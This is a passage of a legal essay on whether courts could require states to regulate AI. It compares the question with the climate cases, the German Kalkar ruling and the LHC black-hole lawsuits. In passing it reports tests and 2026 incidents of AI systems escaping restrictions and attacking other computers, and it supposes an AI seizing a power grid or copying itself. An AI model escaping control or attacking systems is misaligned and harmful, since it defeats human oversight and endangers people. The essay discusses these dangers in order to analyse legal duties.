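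Parliament could make such restrictions less likely by acting early. If all AI chips sold from 2028 had to keep a secure record of large training runs, inspectors could check those records in 2034. If parliament waited until 2034, millions of chips would lack this feature, and it might have to confiscate some of them. As with electric cars, early notice would give companies time to develop a less restrictive alternative.

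The claimant could also ask for a modest order like the one in the Bonaire case. Parliament would have to state in advance which controls will apply once models reach certain capabilities, but it would choose both the capabilities and the controls.

### Where the AI version is weak

AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, because harmless models do not each add a fixed amount to the risk of catastrophe. In January 2022 the German constitutional court refused to hear complaints that several states lacked adequate climate laws, because those states had no carbon budgets of their own for lax laws to use up. Someone suing for AI regulation would face the same objection at the national level.

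It is also uncertain whether early AI rules would preserve anyone's freedom. Burning less coal today leaves Germany more of its carbon budget in 2035, but if it inspects a few AI developers today, training methods will still improve elsewhere and the cost of a dangerous model will still fall. The argument that early rules preserve freedom is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them, and the state cannot recall the copies. A claimant could plausibly argue that allowing publication now leaves only harsher options later, such as controls on everyone able to run the model.

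The later restrictions must also be predictable. In *Neubauer*, the constitution would have required them, because Article 20a and the Paris goal set a limit. In an AI case, the claimant would have to rely on the state's duty to protect life, and the German court lets parliament choose how to fulfil that duty. Parliament might impose harsh controls in 2034, or it might instead rely on vaccines, better computer security or safer models. The danger might also never arise. A court therefore could not find that today's law had already made the loss of freedom inevitable.

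An AI claim therefore resembles *Kalkar* more than *Neubauer*. In *Kalkar*, the judges in Münster also warned that a new technology would lead to restrictions on freedom, and the Constitutional Court answered that it could not foresee whether they were right. By 2021, when it decided *Neubauer*, the court could make such a forecast about carbon dioxide using a temperature limit and decades of measurements.

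Article 20a would help a claimant seeking AI regulation only in some cases. It protects the natural environment, so its special duty of care might apply to a pathogen that could wipe out wild animals, but hardly to an AI system that took over a power grid. In the power grid case, the claimant would have to persuade the court to apply a similar duty of care under the right to life. Even then, the warnings would have to be "sufficiently reliable". Records of AI agents breaking out of tests might meet that standard as evidence of further break-ins, but a survey of researchers' guesses about extinction probably would not.

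Even a successful claimant might gain little. As in the Netherlands, much of the necessary legislation would have to come from the EU. Where parliament was free to act, it could comply with the order by announcing strict controls on models so capable that nobody expects to build them for decades.

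## The collider complaints: courts and a small alleged chance of global destruction

In 2008, opponents of a new particle collider near Geneva went to courts in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Strasbourg because they feared it would destroy the Earth. They lost every case. The Swiss court dismissed the claim because the laboratory had immunity, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained in some detail what evidence a person needs before the state must act on such a warning.

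### The collider and the black holes

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory on the Swiss-French border. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) accelerates two beams of protons to almost the speed of light in a 27-kilometre underground ring and collides them. CERN designed it to reach seven times the collision energy of the next most powerful collider.

Critics worried about several hypothetical products of these collisions. One was the strangelet, a lump of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, but most of the argument was about microscopic black holes. Any made in the collider would be far smaller than an atom and could grow only by running into other particles. Otto Rössler, a biochemist and chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, calculated that one might still consume the Earth in little more than five years.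 A physicist whom CERN asked to comment called his argument invalid and inconsistent.

In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) recounts how physicists' reasons for believing the LHC was safe changed several times. In 1999 a group reviewing an older collider on Long Island wrote that an accelerator powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions. In its 2003 safety study, CERN accepted that this could happen but argued that the black holes would evaporate almost at once by giving off radiation that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, wrote with a colleague that it was an open question whether real black holes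 emit it.

CERN then relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the planet. In the collider, two protons meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels out, so a black hole might stay in the Earth.

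Two physicists, Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, tried to close the gap. They first calculated how long a stable black hole would take to consume the Earth. In some versions of physics it would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime, but in a universe with five dimensions the minimum was 300,000 years, which they thought was too short to be reassuring. So they looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole and found eight suitable white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars. Cosmic rays have been hitting these too, so if such collisions made dangerous black holes, the white dwarfs should no longer exist.

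Giddings and Mangano concluded in 2008 that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Five CERN physicists, including Mangano, used this work in the laboratory's official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), and wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the report "proof". As Johnson points out, descriptions of the danger went from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible without any new evidence.

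The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that physicists cannot reliably predict how the smallest black holes behave, and that these might pass through a white dwarf as well. Giddings and Mangano replied to another of his arguments but had not answered this one when Johnson wrote in 2009.

Johnson treats the replaced arguments as a reason for distrust. Their replacement can also be a sign that science was working, since the white dwarfs provided evidence where the 2003 study had only a theory. But it shows that physicists expressed more certainty in 1999 and 2003 than was justified.

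### A complaint from Zurich

The German complainant lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She wanted Germany, as a member state, to seek a decision in CERN's council limiting the collisions to energies that older machines had already used, at least until experiments had disproved the warnings. She didn't ask the court to close the collider. Germany had one vote out of twenty, so the other members could have rejected the limit even if she had won her case.

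She relied on the state's duty to protect life. The administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused her an urgent order in 2008, and she turned to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 February 2010, the court declined to hear her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

The judges did not make her wait for a full trial in the lower courts first. A trial would not have finished before the collider reached the energy she feared, and if her fear was correct, she would lose her rights for good. This helps anyone who sues over a future catastrophe, because a court could otherwise call the claim premature until it was too late.

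The legal standard was also favourable. The judges held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, they must be ruled out for all practical purposes on the basis of current science and technology. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way a catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself participating in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

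### What she had to show

The complainant failed because her warning did not meet the court's minimum requirements for evidence. She first had to show that there was a danger at all, and for this it was not enough to point to a few isolated warnings. The judges also expected the following:

- The warning must deal with the attempts to refute it, at a technical level appropriate to the field. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough.
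- It must not depend on assumptions that contradict the field's established knowledge.
- Other people must be able to check the alleged chain of events independently. A complainant cannot invent one for a particular experiment and offer the feared disaster as proof that the experiment is dangerous.

She had attacked a theorem, presumably Hawking's, that the collider's safety did not depend on. Her criticism had become largely irrelevant once the safety argument relied on white dwarfs instead of black hole evaporation. She added ideas about an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", but by her own account nobody had published these or worked them out even in outline.

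As far as the judges could tell from her documents, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most scientists ruled out those premises. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about."

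She demanded that the state disprove the warning. The judges refused to reverse the burden of proof in this way because anyone could then stop any research project by composing a warning to fit it. Officials would also be unable to tell relevant warnings from what the judges called hypothetical prophecies.

### Why the size of the harm was not enough

Although the court had just held that larger harms require less probability, it ruled that even a warning about the destruction of the planet obliges the state to intervene only if someone has substantiated it. That includes showing at least a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster.

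Suppose a man claims that a new radio telescope will attract hostile aliens who will kill everyone, and a woman claims that only the telescope can give us time to prepare for them. Both describe an unlimited loss, so a judge cannot use the size of the loss to decide whether to allow the telescope. The judge needs some evidence that makes one story more believable than the other.

The court distinguished its nuclear cases on the same basis. In *Kalkar*, nobody disputed that plutonium was deadly, and the question was whether engineers could contain it. The collider complainant wanted the state to remove a danger she hadn't plausibly shown to exist.

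The judges left the weighing of scientific opinion to the government. It has to consider all tenable views, exhaust the available sources of knowledge and obtain an expert analysis of the risk, but it doesn't have to follow every view. Courts check only whether it has met these duties. The government may rely on established knowledge even though, as the judges acknowledged, later experience may correct any of it.

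This division of labour makes sense, but it depends on who carries out the analysis. The judges described the published safety arguments without asking how independent of CERN the people making them were. A later German ruling has the same weakness. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia announced that CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports ruled out a hazard according to the state of science. Citing the reports together hides that the 2008 report had largely replaced the 2003 report's argument about black holes.

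### Hawaii and Strasbourg

Two private individuals, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued several US agencies and CERN in the federal court in Hawaii that later dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI*. They relied on a statute that requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions. At best they would have got a delay while officials wrote the statement, but that might have given opponents time to win over the public.

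On 26 September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* because the United States was not involved enough in the project for the statute to apply. Without ridiculing the claim, she wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

Tan reports in a student-edited technology law review that the government had also argued that Sancho had no personal injury, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to harm him. Judge Hurwitz made much the same argument in *Juliana* when he responded to the comparison with an asteroid.

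Wagner appealed, and on 24 August 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed his case for lack of standing. The court required a "credible threat of harm" and found that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". The judges added that the US government did not control the collider, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of nuclear physicists, had similarly argued that the project would continue without the United States, which paid only about 10% of the costs.

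The American judges therefore ended their analysis at much the same point as the German judges, but said less about what would have made the threat credible.

Other opponents, including Rössler, applied to the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to stop the launch while it considered their case. Johnson reports that the court refused this request on 29 August 2008 in a short email that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* noted that the court still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life. The court appears not to have published a judgment on that question, so the refusal is very little evidence of how it would treat a small chance of a global disaster.

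### Johnson's proposals for judges

Johnson wrote his article because he expected courts to face more such cases, including some about intelligent machines, and thought their usual methods would fail. One example is the American test for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until trial. In one version, a claimant must show that refusing the order would cause them much more hardship than granting it would cause the defendant, and that the case raises "serious questions". The destruction of the Earth would easily outweigh the delay of an experiment, but to decide whether the questions are serious, a judge would have to understand physics that even many physicists can't follow.

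Rules on expert evidence offer courts little help. American judges ask, among other things, whether other people can test a theory and whether scientists generally accept it. Nobody can safely test whether the collider destroys the Earth. Even years of running it would not settle this, because a black hole might grow unnoticed for a long time. Scientists overwhelmingly accepted CERN's position, but about half of the world's particle physicists came to CERN for their research, so treating their agreement as decisive would let them judge their own experiment.

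Johnson also rejects cost-benefit analysis. Judge Richard Posner had tried it for the collider on Long Island, valuing human extinction at $600 trillion and putting its probability at one in 10 million a year. He calculated a net loss of about $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses slightly, reducing the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raising the yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. The result is even less stable if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because a probability of zero then gives an expected loss of zero, while one in a trillion gives an infinite expected loss. The phrase "no risk of any significance" could mean either probability.

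Johnson suggests that a judge look instead at the people and institutions behind the safety argument. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory could be defective, whether the scientists could have made mistakes, whether people were too ready to believe reassurances or neglected the danger, and whether bias or outside influence affected the result.

His history of the collider gives a judge evidence to examine under each heading. On theory, the idea of extra dimensions overturned the 1999 assurance within two years. On mistakes, very few people could check a paper as complex as the one on white dwarfs. On credulity, CERN's committee presented a cautious conclusion as proof. On bias, CERN employed all five people who wrote the 2008 report, and physicists remembered that Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993 and that many of their colleagues had lost their jobs. CERN's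 John Ellis told staff he wanted to give them "ammunition" to persuade the public.

A judge can understand evidence of bias without a degree in physics. But every new technology has experts whose careers depend on it, so a test for bias could make almost any consensus look suspicious. Critics can have motives too, such as attention. Evidence of bias weakens a scientist's reassurance, but the scientist may still be right, and the evidence doesn't show how a black hole would survive and grow.

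For this reason, Johnson's inquiries would not have saved the German complaint, which needed an account of how the disaster would happen. They would be more useful for checking whether the government had analysed the risk properly. If officials had merely copied the conclusions of CERN's own staff, a court could require them to obtain an independent review without having to decide who was right about black holes.

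American courts are not always so demanding about probability. Johnson cites *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), in which a railway in Kentucky wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside. Experts were evenly divided on the danger, and the trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. An appeals court reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But everyone knew that a mountain can slide if miners remove its supports, so the railway did not have to prove that a slide was possible.

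### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10^-40. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why a judge should not find such a number as comforting as it looks. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they assume that the argument behind the calculation is sound, but the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake.

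Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product is the chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens, and the second is the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose the safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, and one safety argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this one is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The calculation is:

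P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so it would still be about one in a million if the scientists reduced their estimate to 10^-40. Past a certain point, only a more reliable argument can lower the estimated overall risk.

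Adding a second, independent argument can make a safety case more reliable. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. This partly answers Johnson's criticism of CERN, because the argument based on white dwarfs could still hold even if Hawking was wrong. But the arguments must be independent, and two reports from the same laboratory may share a mistake.

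The formula also has a weak point, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Even if the argument about white dwarfs were flawed, the collider would be dangerous only if it produced black holes that failed to evaporate and grew quickly. If the chance of that were one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the first example would go back to about one in a billion.

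A claimant could therefore use the formula to challenge a tiny probability estimate, but not to prove a danger. Any scientific argument might be wrong, and the German court would not accept that as a reason to stop every experiment. The claimant has to give a reason to think this particular argument is flawed and that a flaw would matter.

### AI under the German standard

Nearly all physicists disagreed with the complainant in Zurich, and the collider's operator denied any danger. Someone who warned the same court about AI would start from a better position. AI researchers are divided, and many of them put the chance of a catastrophe well above zero. Some developers agree. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

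Johnson's concern about bias also applies differently to AI companies. CERN's physicists had an interest in saying that their machine was safe, whereas an AI company that calls its technology dangerous appears to speak against its interest. The company may have other motives, such as impressing investors or encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford, so a judge shouldn't take the admission as proof. When the same company reports that its latest model is safe to release, it has an interest in saying so, as CERN's physicists did. Its argument is also more likely to be flawed than theirs, because researchers understand AI systems less well than physicists understand protons.

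Because experts are divided, a complaint about AI would probably meet part of the German court's demand. The warnings are not isolated, scientists discuss them, and they don't contradict established knowledge, because no accepted theory rules out a loss of control. Unlike in the collider case, the government could not say that science excludes the danger.

The claimant would still need to set out a chain of events that others can check, and the result would depend on the danger. If the complaint concerned a model that helps someone spread a deadly pathogen, nobody would dispute that pathogens kill, and the parties would argue about how much the model helps and whether safeguards work. Such a case would be close to *Kalkar*. Extinction through a loss of control would be harder to establish. Tests and the incidents of 2026 support the first steps, in which a system escapes its restrictions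 and attacks other computers. The later steps, in which it gains enough power to kill everyone and nobody can stop it, rest mostly on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. A claimant who published that reasoning in detail and answered the main objections would do much better than the woman in Zurich, but the judges might still find the last steps impossible to check.

Even if the court accepted the warning, the claimant would only have shown that the duty to protect applies. The state would then have to take "suitable" precautions, but the government and parliament would largely decide which ones are suitable. Disagreement among experts would help them here, because courts let the government choose between tenable scientific views. The stricter duty to stop applies only where the state takes part in the dangerous activity itself, as it might if a ministry funded an AI system that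 could copy itself to other computers.

The claimant's best request might therefore be for an independent assessment of the risk. The court has already held that officials must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and obtain an expert analysis, and it could enforce this without deciding which experts are right. A government that had never commissioned such an analysis, or had relied only on what the developers told it, would struggle to defend itself.

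## KlimaSeniorinnen and the human rights claim over AI

In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the collider and gave no reasons. In 2024 it ruled at length on another global danger, climate change, after a group of older Swiss women complained that their country was doing too little about it. That judgment is the best guide to what the court might require of a state that fails to regulate AI.

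### Who could complain

KlimaSeniorinnen ("climate seniors") is an association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, whose average age is 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. In 2016 the association and four individual women asked the Swiss authorities to reduce emissions faster. The environment department rejected the request on 25 April 2017, according to the University of Victoria's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz et al. v. Federal Department of the Environment* (2026). Two Swiss courts then dismissed their appeals without deciding whether the country's climate policy was adequate.

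The European Convention on Human Rights does not let people sue purely in the public interest. An applicant must be a victim, and climate change affects everyone to some degree. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights therefore set an "especially high" threshold for individuals, who must face intense exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection.

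None of the four women met the test for victim status. Three of them had submitted medical records and described how they suffered in the heat, but the judges thought the women could cope by taking reasonable precautions. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

The judges allowed the association to sue because they applied a different test to it. An association may act for people whom climate change threatens if it is lawfully established, exists to defend their human rights and genuinely represents them. It does not have to show that any of its members could have sued alone. The result is odd, since the judges turned away four women with medical records but heard an association of women like them. But they wanted to limit the number of cases while still allowing some challenge to governments. They also thought associations could speak for people who will suffer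 most from climate change and have little influence on policy today.

### The gaps in Swiss law

Sixteen of the seventeen judges found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to private and family life. They held that it entitles people to effective protection from serious effects of climate change on their life, health and well-being. A state's main duty is to adopt binding rules and apply them. To decide whether a state has done enough, the court asks whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

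- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- set intermediate targets that are capable of reaching that goal;
- provide evidence that they are meeting the targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently.

The judges assess the state's conduct as a whole, so one failing is not necessarily a violation. The state must also give the public access to the relevant studies and take people's views into account.

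Swiss law required a 20% reduction in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although the government had noted in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to achieve 25 to 40%. The actual reduction averaged about 11% from 2013 to 2020. In June 2021 voters rejected a stricter law in a referendum. Parliament then extended the old rules to 2024 and passed a new act with targets from 2031, so no target covered 2025 to 2030. The judges held that Switzerland was responsible for this gap however it organised its legislation.

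Switzerland had no carbon budget either. The government said there was no established method for calculating one. KlimaSeniorinnen estimated that Switzerland would use up an equal per-person share of the world's budget by about 2034 even if it met its planned targets. The judges did not adopt this figure, but they doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them in some way.

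All seventeen judges also found that Switzerland had violated the association's right of access to a court, because the Swiss courts had never seriously considered its case.

### Narrow latitude on aims, wide latitude on means

The Strasbourg court usually leaves states some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation, in how they comply with the Convention. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it gave states little latitude over whether to fight climate change and what targets to set, but a great deal over how to meet those targets. Switzerland could therefore choose between taxing petrol and subsidising heat pumps, but it had to set a target for 2030.

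The judges gave states little discretion over their climate aims for two main reasons. The threat was grave, and states had already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. Only the first reason could support the same approach to AI.

The judges left the choice of measures to Switzerland, writing that the subject was too complex for them to be "detailed or prescriptive", and awarded the association €80,000 for its costs. The Dutch courts ordered much more in *Urgenda*. But a Strasbourg judgment binds the state, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's 46 members, supervises compliance.

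Tim Eicke, the British judge who was the only dissenter on Article 8, agreed with his colleagues about the danger of climate change. He objected that they had created a new right with no basis in the Convention and gone "well beyond" the permissible limits of interpretation.

### Switzerland's response

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations in which they accused the court of judicial activism. They said Switzerland had no reason to do more because its climate policy already met the judgment's requirements. In August the government also said that Switzerland met them, and it criticised the court's decision to let associations sue.

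The government had a reasonable point about the missing targets. The judges had considered Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024. A month later, before they delivered the judgment, parliament passed a law that requires Switzerland to halve its emissions by 2030. The law has been in force since January 2025 and fills the gap in targets between 2025 and 2030.

The argument about a carbon budget remains unsettled. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers asked Switzerland to show that its policy rested on some quantification of national emissions. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Committee later requested another report in 2026 because it still considered implementation insufficient. The case was still under supervision as of November 2025. The Committee can keep a case on its agenda for years and put diplomatic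 pressure on a government, but it cannot pass a Swiss law.

### Dangers that nobody has proved

KlimaSeniorinnen won under Article 8, and the judges left open whether Article 2, the right to life, also applied. Someone who fears that AI will kill people would naturally rely on Article 2, and the court's earliest cases under that article concerned much smaller dangers.

In 1988 a former teacher in London shot and wounded a boy he was obsessed with and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, that someone's criminal acts pose a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. It found that the police had not known enough for this duty to apply. The test is strict because the police cannot guard everyone who might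 be in danger.

The court requires more of states that permit dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Two years earlier, experts had warned the authorities of the risk of an explosion. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities, and must require those responsible to protect people from the risks. The state has this duty of preventive regulation even when no specific person is known to be under threat.

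*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended much of this duty to natural disasters, after officials left damaged defences unrepaired and a mudslide hit the town of Tyrnauz. Druzin and colleagues rely on this case to argue that a state must also protect people from threats that no human controls, such as an escaped AI system.

But people had already died in Istanbul and Tyrnauz, and nobody doubted that methane explosions and mudslides could happen. The officials knew what kind of disaster to expect, though not when. Experts disagree about whether AI would cause a disaster at all.

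*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) deals more directly with scientific uncertainty. A dam at a gold mine in Baia Mare burst in January 2000 and released water contaminated with cyanide. A father and son who lived nearby could not prove that the pollution had made the son's asthma worse. The court still found that Romania had violated Article 8, because the authorities had not properly assessed the mine's risks or informed the residents. It cited the precautionary principle in support. A state can therefore violate the Convention by failing to investigate a danger, even if applicants cannot prove that it made them ill.

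In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), the court took a similar approach to the right to life. Criminal groups had spent decades dumping and burning waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, where about 2.9 million people live. The applicants did not have to prove that the waste had caused a particular cancer. The judges held that scientific uncertainty about the waste's exact effects on health did not excuse Italy from its duty to protect people, and found that Italy had not responded with the necessary urgency. They gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring system and a public information platform.

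Italy thus received more specific instructions than Switzerland had. But the general danger was well established, since toxic waste can cause cancer and investigators had documented the dumping. It was still uncertain how badly the dumping had harmed each resident.

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights described the threat that triggers Article 2 as "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable". The threat must also be reasonably close in place and time, although the judges were willing to interpret this requirement in light of the irreversible effects of climate change. An AI catastrophe would certainly be serious, but a claimant's main difficulty would be showing that the threat is sufficiently ascertainable.

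### Precaution in the 2025 advisory opinions

Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in July 2025. Such opinions do not bind states, but other courts often follow them.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held unanimously that states have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. States must use due diligence, the effort reasonably expected of a state in their position, and this includes regulating private companies. The court treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay prevention. It described precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not make it an independent duty to regulate.

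The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, went further. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and, because the danger is so great, required states to exercise "enhanced" due diligence. It also told them to apply precaution where damage might be serious or irreversible. A narrow majority held that no state may ever permit human conduct that could irreversibly destroy the balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. A claimant could cite this holding against an AI system that might release a deadly pathogen into nature, but the judges were writing about the environment.

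The danger in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, as in *Urgenda*, was well established, so neither opinion shows how the judges would rule if experts disagreed about whether a danger existed.

### The argument of Druzin, Boute and Ramsden

The case that Druzin and colleagues make for a duty to regulate AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
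2. It applies to dangers outside the environment.
3. The right to life requires states to act against grave threats that are uncertain and not imminent.
4. AI may be a threat of this kind.
5. States must therefore regulate AI.

Many treaties include precaution, among them those on climate change, marine pollution and biodiversity. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed "a trend" towards making it customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The best authority against treating precaution as a general principle is a 2006 World Trade Organization panel report on European restrictions on genetically modified crops. The panel wrote that lawyers still disagreed about the principle's status, and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

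Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the panel's view in a footnote and answer it by citing widespread state practice and newer decisions. In 2024, for example, the law of the sea tribunal said that states "must apply the precautionary approach" when they deal with marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The International Court of Justice's opinion also supports them, but precaution used as a guide to interpretation cannot by itself create a duty to regulate AI. That limit matters less for a European claimant, who does not need to prove that precaution is a general principle of law because the Strasbourg court already uses it to interpret Articles 2 and 8.

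The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that precaution in general international law applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite the same article to show that precaution can require action and not merely permit it. Trouwborst accepts that duty, but his limit on it weakens their case because most AI risks are not environmental.

They reply that states have long applied precaution to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They add that environmental law has always partly aimed to protect people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration covers the natural and the "man-made" environment, and the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns.

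The examples from public health give less support than they seem to for court-ordered regulation. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a state "may" provisionally restrict a product when the evidence is insufficient, so the agreement permits precaution without requiring it. EU courts have used stronger language. In *Artegodan v. Commission* (2002), the General Court wrote that precaution requires authorities to prevent potential risks to health and safety. But drug companies had brought that case to challenge a ban on their slimming pills, and they won, so the court did not order anyone to adopt a precautionary measure.

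For uncertain threats to life, Druzin and colleagues rely partly on the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2019 the Committee wrote that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas and the Committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away.

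The outcome of that case helps them less. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI. Another objection is that an AI catastrophe would hardly satisfy the "real and immediate risk" test in *Osman*.

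The authors reply that the *Osman* test concerns threats to particular people, and that states owe a broader duty when a danger threatens society at large, because otherwise the right to life would offer little protection against the greatest dangers. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Committee's 2019 text, who compared waiting until the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The cases from Istanbul and Campania support this distinction but also suggest its limit, because in each the court could identify a substance known to kill.

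**AI as a threat that justifies action.** John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity at all. He adds that regulating now would delay those benefits, and that regulators will know more later. His argument is stronger than one about lost profits because some of the delayed benefits would be medicines. If an AI system could help cure a common cancer, a state that delayed it by five years would also have to answer for the deaths an earlier cure could have prevented.

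Druzin and colleagues answer that international law requires cost-effective precautions but does not require their benefits to exceed their costs. A state should choose the cheapest adequate way to reduce the danger. They also note that Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Above all, they reject waiting for proof. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," a representative of small island states said in 1991 of conclusive proof of climate change.

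This is a good answer to McGinnis's proposal to postpone all regulation. It works less well against his point about benefits, because a rule cannot be cost-effective unless it reduces the danger, and experts disagree about which rules would do so. An obligation to report serious incidents is cheap and unlikely to delay any medicine. A ban on training larger models might delay many, and justifying it would require showing that no cheaper rule was adequate.

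They also favour making developers prove that their models are safe, since developers know most about them. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden. Germany's constitutional court refused to reverse it for the collider.

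If the premises hold, states must have laws that effectively deter threats to life. Drawing on the Strasbourg cases on dangerous activities, Druzin and colleagues say this duty includes licensing, supervision and compulsory safety measures. They leave the form of the regulation to later research and accept that states have a margin of appreciation.

A government can therefore accept the paper's conclusion and argue that it has already complied. The paper states that the EU's AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. But the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks they must assess and reduce. As in Germany, a claimant anywhere in the EU would have to show that the existing duties are inadequate.

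### A claim against the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom would be a better defendant for this reason. It is a party to the Convention but outside the EU, it has no binding rules on frontier AI, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Suppose 3,000 residents form an association to protect people from dangerous AI and complain that the government has violated Articles 2 and 8 because no law requires developers to test their models, contain them or report serious incidents.

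The association could adapt the five requirements in the Swiss judgment. It would ask for a law that defines an unacceptable level of danger, sets dates by which developers must have particular safeguards in place, requires evidence that the safeguards work, and provides for regular updates. It would leave the choice of safeguards to Parliament.

It could also quote Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in September 2026 for a wide-ranging AI bill to address severe risks to human rights. This would help show that the danger is a recognised human rights problem. But a committee can recommend a law that the Convention does not require, and British judges are wary of relying on a committee's opinions because they avoid passing judgment on proceedings in Parliament.

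The association would first have to go to the British courts, where the Human Rights Act lets only victims sue. If it lost there and went to Strasbourg, it would probably fail for lack of standing. An individual member could not show greater exposure to an AI catastrophe than anyone else.

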